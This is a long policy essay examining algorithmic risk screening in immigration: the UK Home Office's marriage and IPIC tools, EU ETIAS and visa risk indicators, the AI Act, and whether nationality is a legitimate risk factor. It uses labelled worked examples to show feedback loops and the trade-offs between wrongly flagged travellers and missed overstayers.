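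The First-tier Tribunal had suggested judicial review as another way to challenge discrimination, and PLP took the first step about two weeks after that ruling. Public Law Project's *Legal action launched over sham marriage screening algorithm* describes a letter of 16 February 2023 in which PLP accused the Home Office of indirect discrimination and excessive secrecy. PLP also argued that the Home Secretary could not lawfully leave the decision to investigate to an algorithm, as would happen if nobody reviewed each fail. The Home Office replied that officials had reviewed every fail since "at least the end of 2021", and that the tool now used six criteria instead of eight. Legal Action Group points out that the department did not explain when or why it had changed them. PLP had spent more than two years asking about a version the department had since replaced. It is unclear whether the threatened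 claim went any further.

### A ranked list for enforcement staff

The Home Office uses IPIC on people it may want to take action against, such as those it could remove from Britain. Eastern Eye (2024) dates it to 2019–2020 and reports that it covered removal cases among about 41,000 asylum seekers. Its inputs include biometric data, ethnicity, health markers and criminal convictions, according to Asian Lite (2024).

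The Home Office's account of IPIC, recorded in the ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), describes a simpler system than the artificial intelligence tool reported in newspapers. The department says staff write "business rules" that include or exclude records with certain conditions. IPIC searches for matching records and lists them in order of priority, each with a recommended next action, and managers can narrow the list. An official then accepts or rejects each recommendation. The department told the ICO that IPIC is not trained on data, does no profiling, and plays no part in deciding visa applications, removal directions or immigration bail.

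A hand-written rule can still have the wrong objective. The stated purpose is to help enforcement staff manage their caseload, which could mean prioritising either dangerous people or people whose cases staff can finish quickly. A rule that favoured quick cases would tend to pick migrants with valid passports and known addresses, including those who had kept in touch with the authorities as instructed. The Home Office hasn't disclosed the rules, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them works this way.

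The department's two main arguments are hard to reconcile. It says that IPIC "merely" suggests which case an official should look at next. But to justify its secrecy, it told the ICO that migrants who knew the rules could make their cases "extremely low priority" and so evade enforcement. If so, a higher priority presumably makes removal more likely.

### When rejecting is harder than accepting

Privacy International feared that officials would rubber-stamp IPIC's recommendations. In comments quoted by The Justice Gap, the group argued that accepting one was "so much easier" than examining it critically and rejecting it. The Home Office replied that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. It added that accepting a recommendation has no effect until someone enters the action in the main casework system, so accepting takes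 some work too.

Rejecting the tool's output could take only the extra time needed to find the flaw, or it could also require a written explanation, like the one ICE requires from a supervisor who overrides its detention score. Either way, the difference in effort would affect individual cases and distort the record of how well the tool performs.

Suppose the department wants to compare two business rules that have each produced 1,000 recommendations. Rule A sometimes picks people who have already left the country, which an official can see at a glance. Rule B often picks people whose case notes suggest they are victims of trafficking, which takes time to establish and explain.

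| | Rule A | Rule B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 300 |
| Of these, obviously wrong | 80 | 30 |
| Rejections if officials reject every wrong one | 100 | 300 |
| Rejections if they reject only the obvious ones | 80 | 30 |
| Apparent accuracy in the second case | 92% | 97% |

Rule B is wrong three times as often as Rule A, but its log looks better. A manager who relied on the log would fix or drop Rule A and give Rule B more work. This can happen even when officials are diligent, because an official with a long list may reasonably spend their time on cases where the mistake is obvious.

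Reading the reasons for rejections, the usual remedy, would not help much here because the important mistakes are among the acceptances, which come without reasons. A blind check of a random sample, like the one in Canada's visa triage, would catch more of them. The Home Office said in a November 2023 freedom of information reply that it checks its data and rules every year using random samples. Those checks could catch mistaken acceptances if the checkers look again at individual cases, but not if they only confirm that the software applied its rule correctly. The department hasn't said which they do. Asking for a one-line reason for acceptances as well as rejections would make the effort of the two decisions more equal, but could produce a lot of boilerplate.

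### Regulators and the position in 2026

The freedom of information request behind the ICO's notice on IPIC dates from October 2023. The Home Office at first refused to release its training materials, and the ICO had to issue a formal notice to get a response to its investigation. In October 2024 the department released redacted user guides and more of its data protection assessment. The ICO upheld the remaining redactions the following month. The Home Office had argued that the earlier marriage decision supported its position because both cases concerned how it sorts its work.

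In that notice, the ICO accepted the Home Office's statements that IPIC does no profiling and makes no automated decisions. But it was ruling on whether the department could withhold information, and it did not investigate whether the tool complied with data protection law. Privacy International asked it to do so on 18 August 2025. The group's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* also covers the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, another algorithm used in immigration enforcement. Computer Weekly reports that the submission is 94 pages long and that an earlier complaint by the group, about the GPS tagging of asylum seekers, succeeded. It is not clear whether the ICO has decided the new complaint.

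The government's guidance *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* now also requires departments to publish a standard record, or show how they plan to, for tools with "a significant influence" on decisions that affect the public. The Home Office has published one for CARS, the visa routing system. Most of what outsiders know about the marriage tool and IPIC still comes from documents that campaigners spent years requesting.

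## The European Union's screening rules for travellers

European Union legislation specifies which evidence and traits the EU's border agency may use to profile travellers, whereas the Home Office has kept the criteria of its marriage tool secret. The rules are part of the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), which will require people who don't need a visa, such as Britons and Americans, to get permission before a short trip to Europe. In 2021 the EU extended nearly the same rules to people who do need a visa, through the Visa Information System (VIS), its member states' shared database of visa applications. ETIAS had not started by late 2026, so there are no results to examine yet.

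### From application to match

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018), travellers apply online and give details such as their nationality, address, education and occupation. The software compares these with migration and police databases, with a watchlist of people linked to terrorism or serious crime, and with "specific risk indicators", which are risk profiles. If nothing matches and the applicant answers no to some background questions, the system grants the authorisation automatically. (EU law calls any match a "hit", including a match with a risk profile.)

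A match goes first to the ETIAS Central Unit, part of the EU's border agency, Frontex. Its staff have 12 hours to check whether the applicant's data correspond to whatever triggered the match. This check is useful for database matches because the applicant may only share a name with someone listed. If the match is to a risk profile, staff can only confirm that the applicant fits it, for example that she is a 28-year-old student from a certain city. This does not test how well the profile predicts what she will do.

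The application then goes to officials in one member state. If the traveller matched only a risk profile, this is usually the state where they plan to stay first. The officials must assess the risk individually and may not decide automatically because of the profile. They can ask for documents, which the applicant has ten days to provide, and can hold an interview in exceptional cases. They must refuse an applicant who misses the deadline or the interview, even if they have found no risk. Applicants without a match never receive these requests, so they can't be refused for failing to answer them.

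### What counts as a risk

The regulation defines an illegal immigration risk as the risk that someone will not fulfil the conditions for entering and staying in the Schengen area. Article 33, reproduced in *The ETIAS screening rules and the ETIAS watchlist*, lists the evidence that the European Commission may use to define such risks more precisely:

| Evidence | What it records |
| --- | --- |
| Abnormal rates of overstaying in a group | What travellers did after admission |
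| Abnormal rates of refusal of entry in a group | Border guards' decisions |
| Abnormal rates of refused authorisations in a group, on risk grounds | Officials' decisions on earlier ETIAS applications |
| Correlations between answers on the form and overstays or refusals of entry | Both conduct and decisions |
| Member states' own evidence on overstays, refusals of entry and security threats | Both conduct and decisions |
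| Disease outbreaks and epidemic risks | Public health |

The Commission must then specify particular risks and review them at least every six months. The Central Unit turns them into indicators by combining traits. The rules for visas, in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/1134* (2021), use almost the same evidence, with refused visas in place of refused authorisations, but a slightly different list of traits:

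| Trait | ETIAS | Visas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age range, sex and nationality | Yes | Yes |
| Country and city of residence | Yes | Yes |
| Occupation | Yes | Yes |
| Level of education | Yes | No |
| Purpose of travel | No | Yes |
| Countries of destination and first entry | No | Yes |

Both laws prohibit indicators based solely on sex or age, but neither extends this prohibition to nationality. An indicator is supposed to be a combination of data, yet it needs to include only "one or several" of the listed traits. The Dutch foreign ministry's rule is stricter as written because it requires at least three traits.

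The ETIAS regulation also bans indicators based on information that reveals a person's race, ethnic or social origin, religion, property or several other characteristics. This ban is hard to reconcile with the list of permitted traits. City of residence can reveal a good deal about ethnic origin in a country where an ethnic minority is concentrated in one city, and having no schooling often reveals something about social origin. The ban's effect will depend largely on whether the Central Unit reads it as covering only explicit information or also features that act as proxies for it.

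On one reading, the ban is weaker in the visa rules, which prohibit indicators based "solely on a person's sex or age or on information revealing" the protected characteristics. If "solely" applies to the whole list, an indicator could use such information as long as it also used something else. The preamble contains the stricter version, so the weaker wording was probably careless drafting. But a preamble guides the interpretation of a law and can't override its articles.

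### A loop in the legislation

In its *Commission Delegated Decision of 23.11.2021* (2021), the European Commission took the first step by telling the Central Unit to analyse data to define "the risks of overstaying, refusal of entry or refusal of travel authorisation". This list combines a traveller's possible behaviour, overstaying, with two decisions that officials might make about a traveller.

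There is a case for counting refusals of entry. Border guards are supposed to refuse people who don't meet the conditions of entry, which is close to how the regulation defines the risk, and someone turned away at the airport can't then be recorded as overstaying. Counting refused authorisations is harder to defend. Officials refuse an authorisation when they judge that the applicant poses a risk, so the rule partly defines a group as risky because officials have already judged its members to be risky.

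The loop could be stronger than in the British and Dutch systems, where an official decided every application and every group therefore had some refusals. ETIAS grants an authorisation automatically unless something matches, so officials get few chances to refuse people in a group with no indicator. Suppose two groups each send 10,000 applications and are equally likely to overstay, but only group A has an indicator:

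| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refused after a match with a database | 50 | 50 |
| Matched only the risk indicator | 2,000 | 0 |
| Of these, refused as a risk | 100 | 0 |
| Total refusal rate | 1.5% | 0.5% |

At the next review, group A's refusal rate is three times group B's. All 100 extra refusals may have been correct, but officials might have found as many grounds for refusal in group B if they had examined 2,000 of its applications.

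The same figures could also count against the indicator, since officials cleared 1,900 of the 2,000 people it flagged. A reviewer who compared refusal rates between groups would conclude that the indicator reflected a real risk, while one who looked at the share of matches that officials cleared might delete the indicator. The regulation requires the Central Unit to evaluate indicators after use, but Article 33 doesn't specify which measure to apply.

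The law contains some safeguards. Article 33 counts only refusals based on a risk, which should exclude refusals for a missed deadline. The Commission's decision also allows, but does not require, the Central Unit to ask member states why a group has an abnormal rate, and they might point out that the indicator itself was the cause.

Border checks could create a second feedback loop. Officials who are unsure whether to refuse someone can grant the authorisation with a flag that recommends a second-line check, a closer examination on arrival. The traveller can't see the flag. Border guards will probably refuse entry to a larger share of the people they examine closely, and those refusals can then help to define a risk.

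The visa loop has more data to start with. ETIAS has no refusals to count before it begins, so its first indicators will have to rest on other evidence. The VIS has been operating since 2011 and holds the member states' visa decisions, including Dutch ones. If the Dutch intensive track causes extra refusals, they could contribute to an EU indicator that consulates of other countries would then apply. (The clause on refused visas refers to groups of "visa holders", although someone whose application fails doesn't hold one.)

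### Overstays in the Entry/Exit System

The Entry/Exit System (EES) records when non-EU travellers enter and leave, and identifies them by their faces and fingerprints. Its records are a much closer measure of whether visitors go home on time than refusal rates are. The system has been fully operating since 10 April 2026, according to Caribbean News Digital's *La Unión Europea mantiene la incertidumbre sobre la fecha de lanzamiento*. However, Corry (2026), in *NINE EU member states quietly given extra time*, reports that nine countries may delay full enforcement, even though the formal grace period ended on 6 September.

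Gaps in the records could make travellers who left on time look like overstayers. Suppose 100,000 people visit from one country and 1,000 of them overstay. If border guards fail to record 2 per cent of the other 99,000 departures, the system will show 2,980 apparent overstayers, almost three times the true number. A nationality would then seem riskier if its members tended to fly home from a country with patchy exit records. The Central Unit would need to check the quality of each country's exit records before it called any group's rate abnormal.

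In its decision, the Commission also asks the Central Unit to consider the absolute number of overstayers, which depends heavily on how many people travel. For example, a country with 5 million visitors and an overstay rate of 0.2 per cent would produce 10,000 overstayers, while a country with 50,000 visitors and a rate of 4 per cent would produce 2,000. Yet a visitor from the second country would be twenty times as likely to overstay.

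Selective labels are a serious problem in overstay data on visa applicants, since consulates have already refused many of them. The problem is much smaller for the people ETIAS will cover. They can currently travel without prior authorisation, so their overstay rates leave out few people besides those border guards turn away.

While ETIAS is delayed, the EES is building a record of how visa-exempt travellers behave without advance screening. This record can continue to grow after the launch, because the regulation makes ETIAS optional for at least its first six months. If the Central Unit keeps these early figures, it can later compare them with each group's refusal rate to find out whether officials are refusing groups that used to go home on time.

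ETIAS has been delayed, and no new start date has been announced. The Connexion's *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes* reports that the official ETIAS website has removed the previous date, the last quarter of 2026. In July the Commission told the consumer group Which? that it would set a date "once all conditions are in place" (*European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*). There was still no date by mid-October, and Corry (2026), in *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites*, attributed the delay to the EES. Traveltalk cites a *Financial Times* report that eu-LISA, the agency developing the software, no longer considered a 2026 launch feasible. The VIS database is in use, but it is less clear when consulates will start applying the new visa indicators.

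### Who checks the indicators

The Central Unit writes the indicators, assesses them before use, evaluates them afterwards, and decides when to revise or delete them. It also carries out the regular audits of how the indicators affect fundamental rights, so the body that designs the system also does much of the evaluating.

The ETIAS Central Unit must consult the ETIAS Screening Board, which consists of representatives of the member states' ETIAS units, Frontex and the EU police agency Europol. The Screening Board has to consider the recommendations of the Fundamental Rights Guidance Board, whose five members come from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), the EU's two data protection bodies, Frontex's fundamental rights office and a forum that advises Frontex. The rights board can see the audits and must publish an annual report, but it can't block an indicator. The visa rules set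 up a similar pair of boards.

The rights board has at least started early. According to eucrim's *First Report of ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board Available*, its work in 2023 included the development of the screening rules. FRA's *ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board meets* records that in June 2025 the members discussed the method behind the rules and the criteria for assessing indicators before use. FRA reports that they discussed the evaluations again in April 2026. These meetings could make a difference if the members persuaded the Central Unit to judge indicators by overstays and cleared matches instead of refusal rates. FRA's short notices don't include what the members recommended.

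The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU bodies handle personal data. In June 2021, before the Commission adopted its decision, it wanted risk indicators that keep "to a minimum the number of innocent people wrongly identified by the system" (EDPS, 2021). This standard is more demanding than SigmaRed's view that no grouping in the Dutch profiles could be wrong.

It is hard to avoid wrongly flagging many travellers when an indicator can use only general details such as age, nationality and home city. Suppose an indicator flags 10,000 travellers, of whom 2 per cent, or 200, would overstay and 9,800 would go home on time. A narrower indicator might flag only 1,000 of them, of whom 4 per cent, or 40, would overstay. It would inconvenience 960 innocent people instead of 9,800, but it would miss 160 of the 200 overstayers. Keeping the number of wrongly flagged travellers to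 a minimum therefore means deciding how many overstayers to miss, and the strictest reading of that requirement would allow no indicators at all.

The Commission said it had consulted the European Data Protection Supervisor to make sure the decision respected data protection rules. The decision requires member states to support their claims about risky groups with evidence and to review those claims every six months. But it does not define "abnormal" in its instructions for analysing the EU's own statistics, so a group could count as abnormal with a rate ten times the average or only slightly above it. By contrast, the Dutch ministry's thresholds are public, so outsiders can work out how a group gets or loses a risk profile.

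### What a refused traveller learns

Travellers refused an ETIAS authorisation can appeal in the country that made the decision, under its national law. They receive an email that names the responsible office, explains how to appeal and gives the ground for refusal. The ground comes from a fixed list, so an applicant may learn only that she "poses an illegal immigration risk". The email's required contents do not include whether her application matched a risk profile, or which traits caused the match.

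A court may be able to find out more. Officials have to record their reasons in the application file, and the system logs the data connected with any match and who assessed it. This is better than in Canada, where the immigration department deleted officers' Chinook spreadsheets every day. An applicant would still have to appeal, perhaps from another continent, for permission to take a holiday. Many would probably cancel the trip instead, so a low number of appeals would be weak evidence that the indicators work.

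The right of appeal also doesn't cover everyone an indicator affects. Someone who gets an authorisation with a hidden flag has no refusal to appeal, even if border guards then question her for an hour. Visa applicants have a right to appeal when consulates refuse them based on information from the VIS. Consulates must also assess every risk individually.

ETIAS is not allowed to apply its immigration indicators to some family members of EU citizens, because officials can't refuse these relatives an authorisation on immigration grounds.

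### The AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, addresses feedback loops more directly than the ETIAS regulation does. Annex III classes AI systems as high-risk if authorities use them to assess the security, health or irregular migration risk of people who want to enter the EU, or to help examine visa, asylum or residence applications.

Under Article 10, developers of high-risk systems that learn from data must examine that data for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. They must also state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. An agency that used refusals to measure the risk of overstaying would have to write that assumption down, and an auditor could then question it.

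Several governments have defended their systems as performing only a narrow or preparatory task, which is roughly how the Dutch ministry describes its visa tracks. Under the Act, a listed system that performs only such a task is normally not classed as high-risk, but this exception does not apply to systems that profile people.

However, these duties apply only to artificial intelligence, and the Act's preamble excludes software that carries out rules written entirely by humans. The ETIAS regulation describes the screening rules as "an algorithm enabling profiling", which could mean either a trained model or a list of combinations that staff have written by hand after studying the statistics. If the rules are a hand-written list, Frontex could argue that the Act doesn't apply. The Dutch ministry could make the same argument about its if-then rules. Hand-written rules can also have the wrong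 objective, so the legal distinction isn't a very reliable guide to which systems have this problem.

The duties were due to apply to migration tools from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Under the Act as adopted in 2024, AI components of the EU's large databases, including ETIAS, the VIS and the EES, have until the end of 2030 to comply if they enter service before 2 August 2027. On a plain reading, components that enter service later get no such extension, so if ETIAS is delayed past that date, the duties could apply to its AI components three years sooner.

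Even then, the public will see little, because migration authorities enter their systems in a closed section of the Act's otherwise public register of high-risk systems. That section holds fewer details, and only the Commission and certain national regulators can read it. The restriction matters more for tools that national governments build themselves than for ETIAS, whose permitted traits are already in published law. Journalists learned what was in the Dutch risk profiles from a leak, and could not have found it in the register.

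## Whether nationality is a legitimate risk factor

EU law bars border officials from basing a risk indicator on sex or age alone, but it has no such rule for nationality. One reason to treat nationality differently is that visa law already uses it to decide who needs a visa. An Indian needs one to spend a week in Amsterdam, for example, but a Brazilian does not. In written answers that the Tweede Kamer published in September 2023, the Dutch foreign ministry argued that nationality is therefore an inherent part of visa work. It contrasted visas with childcare benefits, where Dutch tax officials had wrongly recorded claimants' nationality.

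The case for using nationality is also practical. Wages, wars and job prospects differ between countries, and so do overstay rates. An agency that ignores a predictor of overstaying has to examine more honest travellers to find the same number of overstayers. The ministry added that sorting applications this way helps tourism and family visits.

The visa list supports the ministry's argument less than the ministry suggested. The list determines who has to apply for a visa, and the Visa Code then requires consulates to assess each applicant individually. The list is also public, so an Indian traveller can look it up, but she can't find out whether she fits a secret profile.

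### What a group rate says about one traveller

Suppose that 5 per cent of visitors of nationality A overstay, compared with 1 per cent of visitors of nationality B. An agency that flags every A national wrongly flags 95 of every 100, even though the fivefold difference in overstay rates seems like a good reason to look closely at them.

With the same figures, how efficient the profile looks depends on the size of each group. If 10,000 people of each nationality come, 500 of the 600 overstayers are A nationals, so the agency can scrutinize five-sixths of the overstayers by examining half of the applications. If 100,000 B nationals come instead, they account for 1,000 of the 1,500 overstayers, and a flag on A misses two-thirds of the overstayers.

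TU/e, a Dutch technical university, points out that accuracy calculated over a group measures how reliable a prediction is for that group, not for an individual member. Every prediction relies on groups, including "people who have travelled before and gone home", but some groups are much more informative than others, and a person can do something to join a group defined by travel history.

Past travel can considerably change a person's estimated risk of overstaying. Suppose that, in both nationalities, 60 per cent of people who would leave on time have a record of returning on time from an earlier trip, compared with only 10 per cent of those who would overstay.

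| | Nationality A | Nationality B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Would overstay | 500 (5%) | 100 (1%) |
| Overstay rate with a compliant trip on record | 0.9% (50 of 5,750) | 0.2% (10 of 5,950) |
| Overstay rate without one | 10.6% (450 of 4,250) | 2.2% (90 of 4,050) |

An A national with a compliant trip on record is less than half as likely to overstay as a B national without one, yet a rule based only on nationality would scrutinise the A national. Nationality still helps predict overstays here, because among people with the same travel record, A nationals overstay about five times as often as B nationals.

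If the agency has time to examine only 4,250 of the 20,000 applications, it could choose them in several ways:

| How the agency chooses 4,250 applications | Would-be overstayers among them | Wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 128 | 4,122 |
| At random among A nationals | 213 | 4,037 |
| At random among people without a compliant trip | 277 | 3,973 |
| A nationals without a compliant trip | 450 | 3,800 |

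With these invented figures, travel history alone works better than nationality alone, and the two together work best. An agency that refused to use nationality would miss 173 overstayers it could otherwise have examined, and opponents of nationality profiling should admit that this is a real drawback.

All 3,800 travellers wrongly flagged by the combined rule are A nationals, compared with about half of those wrongly flagged by the rule based on travel history. Even the combined rule is wrong about roughly 89 of every 100 people it flags.

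### Overstay rates in American policy

The United States has used country overstay rates more openly than any of the systems described so far have. On 4 June 2025 President Trump issued a proclamation that barred or restricted the entry of people from 19 countries. Its stated reasons included terrorism, unreliable identity documents and governments that refuse to take back deported citizens. For most of the countries it also quoted an overstay rate from the Department of Homeland Security's annual report, such as 49.54 per cent for business and tourist visitors from Chad.

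A second proclamation, on 16 December 2025, added more countries, including Nigeria, for which it cited security concerns and an overstay rate of 5.56 per cent among business and tourist visitors. At that rate, about 94 of every 100 of these visitors had left on time. The proclamation still suspended new tourist, business and student visas for Nigerians, with some exceptions, and a record of compliant travel does not exempt an applicant.

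The State Department's visa bonds are a milder rule based on nationality. In August 2025 the department began a twelve-month pilot in which nationals of listed countries who otherwise qualify for a business or tourist visa must deposit $5,000, $10,000 or $15,000. They get the money back if they obey the visa's terms. The department chose the countries partly for their overstay rates. The list started with Malawi and Zambia and had grown to 38 countries by January 2026.

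A bond lets an honest traveller make the trip if she can raise the money. For every 100 visitors from a country with a 5 per cent overstay rate, a $10,000 bond ties up $950,000 of honest visitors' money to deter the other five. It also keeps out people who don't have $10,000 to spare, whether or not they would have overstayed.

The Department of Homeland Security calculates the rates by looking for a departure record for everyone who arrived by air or sea and was due to leave in a given year. It counts people as overstays if they left late or if it has no record of their departure. The rates in the proclamations combine these two groups, so someone who flew home a few days late counts as much as someone who stayed for good.

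As in the EU's Entry/Exit System, someone who has left the country can still lack a departure record. A tourist who flies to Texas and leaves by road for Mexico may look like an overstayer, because the United States has no complete record of exits across its southern border. Canada fills most of the gap in the north by sharing its own entry records. Misspelt names and new passports can also prevent a departure from being matched to an arrival.

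Chad's rate comes from 377 overstays among 761 expected departures. That is enough people to rule out chance as the reason the rate is so high, but it is a small group from which to judge a country of roughly 20 million. Chadians who want to visit as tourists next year may be quite different from those 761.

The American policy uses overstays instead of refusals, which avoids the worst mistake in the British and Dutch systems. But an agency can choose a sensible target and still treat most members of a group wrongly. A ban also keeps officials from collecting evidence that might justify ending it. The June proclamation requires regular reviews, but if hardly any Chadian tourists travel, the reviewers will have no meaningful new overstay rate to consider.

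### Ethnicity and earlier enforcement

A profile that selects Nigerians selects mostly Black people, whatever its author intended. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the Dutch human rights institute, warns that an agency could use nationality to disguise selection by ethnicity. But nationality and ethnicity are legally different. States created nationality as a status to distinguish their citizens from other people, and a person can change it or hold several. The European Court of Human Rights treats distinctions by nationality as suspect, though less so than distinctions by race.

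The institute also warns of a feedback loop, because statistics on rule-breaking partly reflect where officials looked. This objection is stronger for some statistics than for others. The number of people caught working illegally depends heavily on where inspectors went. An overstay rate from complete exit records is much less vulnerable, because the system should log every departure whether or not an official is suspicious. The British and Dutch systems both counted refusals, which are entirely officials' decisions.

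An analyst can't tell from the data alone how much of a gap between two nationalities is real. According to TU/e, an association between a personal trait and an outcome may come from existing inequality or from poor measurement, and telling which requires outside information. An immigration agency could get some of that information by checking a random sample of each nationality equally closely.

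### Why deleting the field may not help

Removing nationality from the system's inputs, the obvious compromise, may change little if the system still uses the place of application. Suppose a ministry's old profile flagged all 10,000 applicants of nationality A, of whom 9,200 apply in the capital of their own country, where 100 B nationals also apply. A new profile that flags everyone who applies in that city covers 92 per cent of A nationals and 1 per cent of B nationals. The main change is that the profile no longer flags the 800 A nationals who live abroad and now flags the 100 B nationals who live in A's country.

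Some people would consider this an improvement, since local wages and safety affect residents of a country whatever passport they hold. Other substitutes are harder to judge. An occupation such as seafarer or domestic worker may be common among applicants from a few countries and rare among others. Travel history is good evidence about an individual, as the example above assumed, but people can build one only if consulates let them travel. If officials have long refused most A nationals, few honest A nationals will have a compliant trip on record. A rule that requires one will then keep A nationals at a disadvantage because of the old refusals, even though it doesn't use nationality.

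Choosing the wrong target makes the problem worse, because a self-learning algorithm will reproduce any link between the outcome it predicts and a protected trait, even if its developers delete particular inputs and retrain it. TU/e concludes that if the resulting difference has no justification, the only algorithmic remedy is a new algorithm with a different target. Deleting nationality from a visa system trained on refusals would therefore leave the main fault, its choice of target, in place.

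Auditors need the deleted field to find out whether any of this has happened. In a Dutch example from outside immigration, DUO, the agency that pays student grants, checked whether students who claimed to live away from their parents did. Its checks fell disproportionately on students with a migration background. TU/e reports that auditors tested the profiling algorithm using the national statistics office's personal records, which include migration background.

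Visa auditors are in a better position, because applicants have to state their nationality. An agency can hide the field from the algorithm and the officials but keep it for auditors, who need it to compare applicants of different nationalities who are alike in other respects. If, among applicants without a compliant trip, the system flags 60 per cent of nationals of country A and 20 per cent of nationals of country B, something other than travel history must explain the gap.

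Deciding how large a gap is acceptable requires a legal and moral judgement. TU/e notes that the American four-fifths rule has no relevance in the Netherlands. SigmaRed used the same lower limit as that rule, 0.8, in its audit of the Dutch visa profiles.

### Permission in Britain, justification in the Netherlands

In Britain, whether immigration staff can lawfully use nationality depends largely on whether ministers have authorised it. Under the Equality Act 2010, ministers can authorise staff to distinguish between people by nationality or by ethnic or national origins, but not by colour. An official who acts within an authorisation doesn't have to show in each case that nationality was a good predictor. The dispute is then about what the authorisation covers. In the streaming tool case, the claimants argued that permission to examine some nationalities more rigorously did not extend to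 making refusals more likely.

Dutch law asks for a justification. The second opinion on the visa profiles that the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken commissioned from Terstegge and Hutter considered whether nationality was ethnic data, which European privacy law protects more strongly than ordinary personal data. They found two tests that gave different answers:

- The Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court, asks whether the information reveals a person's race or ethnicity. Terstegge and Hutter thought that the seven traits in the visa profiles did not, separately or together. (The complete application did, partly because it includes a photograph.)
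- The data protection regulator asks whether an organisation could reasonably foresee that using the information would lead to distinctions by race or ethnic origin. On this test, they concluded that nationality in the profiles was ethnic data, because the ministry could foresee indirect distinctions even if it tried to prevent them.

Under the regulator's stricter test, the ministry could still use nationality if it had an objective justification and a basis in law, and if the profiling was necessary and proportionate. The legal basis was found in Article 21 of the Visa Code, which requires consulates to assess the risk that an applicant presents.

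That step is the weakest part of Terstegge and Hutter's reasoning. Earlier in the same opinion, they wrote that a general power is not enough when data processing might have discriminatory effects, and that the law must describe the power precisely. Article 21 requires a risk assessment but does not describe profiles that combine nationality with age group and occupation. They admitted that applicants could not adequately foresee the profiling, but treated this as a temporary problem that clearer information could address until new EU rules took effect.

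### The Hague judgment and the minister's reading of it

On 14 February 2023 the court of appeal in The Hague (Gerechtshof Den Haag, 2023) ruled on identity checks by the Koninklijke Marechaussee, the Dutch border police. Officers use these checks to look for illegal residents among people who have just arrived from another Schengen country, and they need no suspicion to stop someone. Two travellers sued, and Amnesty International and two other organisations joined the case. One of the travellers was a pilot who lived abroad and worked in the Netherlands. In the spring of 2015 he flew through Rotterdam's airport only four or five times, and the border police checked him three times.

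The state admitted that officers sometimes used ethnic appearance to choose whom to stop, but said they did so only when necessary and always with other indicators. One of its examples was Vietnamese migrants who climb into lorries bound for Britain. It said officers could check two people of Asian appearance if they saw them among parked lorries at three in the morning, near a motorway known for this.

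The court rejected the defence. It reasoned that if officers use ethnicity only when necessary, then in those cases they would not have stopped the person without it. Ethnicity is therefore decisive, even if other indicators are decisive too. Under European human rights case law, nothing can justify a difference in treatment that rests decisively on ethnicity. The court added that the state would have lost under a more lenient test as well, because it had not shown that appearance helps to identify nationality. The court prohibited officers from selecting people for these checks based even partly on race.

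The government did not appeal to the Supreme Court, according to a memo from the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, but the scope of the ruling remained in dispute. Amnesty International (2024) objected that ministers had given parliament a partly incomplete and incorrect description of the ruling.

The foreign ministry went further in the written answers of September 2023, published by the Tweede Kamer, citing the judgment as support for its visa profiles. It said the court had held that distinguishing by nationality in a risk assessment is not in itself discrimination if the distinction is relevant to the right decision on a visa application.

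The judgment contains no such ruling. It is not about visas, and the court did not decide whether nationality is a lawful risk factor. It discussed nationality mainly to explain that this is a legal category, which police can't, in principle, read from someone's appearance. An official may have confused the ruling with advice from the ministry's outside experts, who included the government's own lawyers. Elsewhere in the same answers, the ministry attributed a very similar conclusion to those experts.

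Under the court's reasoning, combining nationality with other traits is not much of a safeguard, although the ministry stresses that its profiles never use nationality alone. Suppose two men of the same age apply at the same consulate for the same kind of trip, and only the one whose nationality fits a risk profile is sent to the intensive track. Nationality was decisive for him, however many other traits the profile contains. Terstegge and Hutter had acknowledged that this could happen. It doesn't make the profiles unlawful, because the absolute ban on decisive use applies to race and ethnicity.

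### When citizenship itself matters

The Dutch human rights institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, proposed a stricter rule in its January 2025 framework. An agency may use nationality in a risk profile only if citizenship is substantively relevant to the breach it is looking for. The institute gives the examples of international sanctions against particular countries and tax offences that only, or mainly, people with several passports can commit. It expects such cases to be rare. Statistics showing that nationality makes checks more effective are not enough, because they establish a correlation and not a substantive link.

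It is hard to say whether visa profiles can legitimately use nationality. Citizenship is relevant to whether someone needs a visa, but less clearly to whether they will overstay. A Yemeni engineer who has lived in Toronto for ten years and a student in Sanaa have the same citizenship but different reasons to return home after a trip. The risk depends mostly on where people live and what they would return to. A ministry could answer that citizenship itself matters when a government refuses to take back its deported nationals. Such a refusal makes an overstay harder to end, but it isn't evidence that one is likely.

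The ministry could also argue that the framework doesn't apply. The institute wrote it for bodies that enforce rules by checking people they don't suspect, whereas a visa applicant has asked the state for a decision. This distinction seems weak when the closer check is meant to find people who might break the rules. The framework's definition of risk profiling also covers general criteria that supposedly predict a breach.

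If nationality passed the relevance test, the agency would still have to show that its profile found more breaches than random checks and that there was no reasonable alternative. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens counts an alternative as reasonable even if it costs marginally more or works slightly less well. In the invented example of 20,000 applicants, the agency selected 277 would-be overstayers for scrutiny using travel history alone, and 450 when it added nationality. An agency with figures like these could fairly say that dropping nationality would make its checks more than slightly less effective. It would still fail the relevance test if the figures were its only reason for using nationality.

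## Which forms of oversight changed a system

Campaigners, inspectors, auditors and the agencies' own staff have all tried to check these systems, with very different results.

| Check | Case | What it revealed | What changed | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lawsuit | British visa streaming tool | The claimants' account of how refusals fed the nationality list | Home Office stopped using the tool | 10 months |
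| Lawsuit | ICE detention in New York | How rarely the office released anyone | A judge ordered individual assessments, but not new software | About a month to the injunction |
| Information request | ICE's detention score | The scoring rules | No known change | Over two years |
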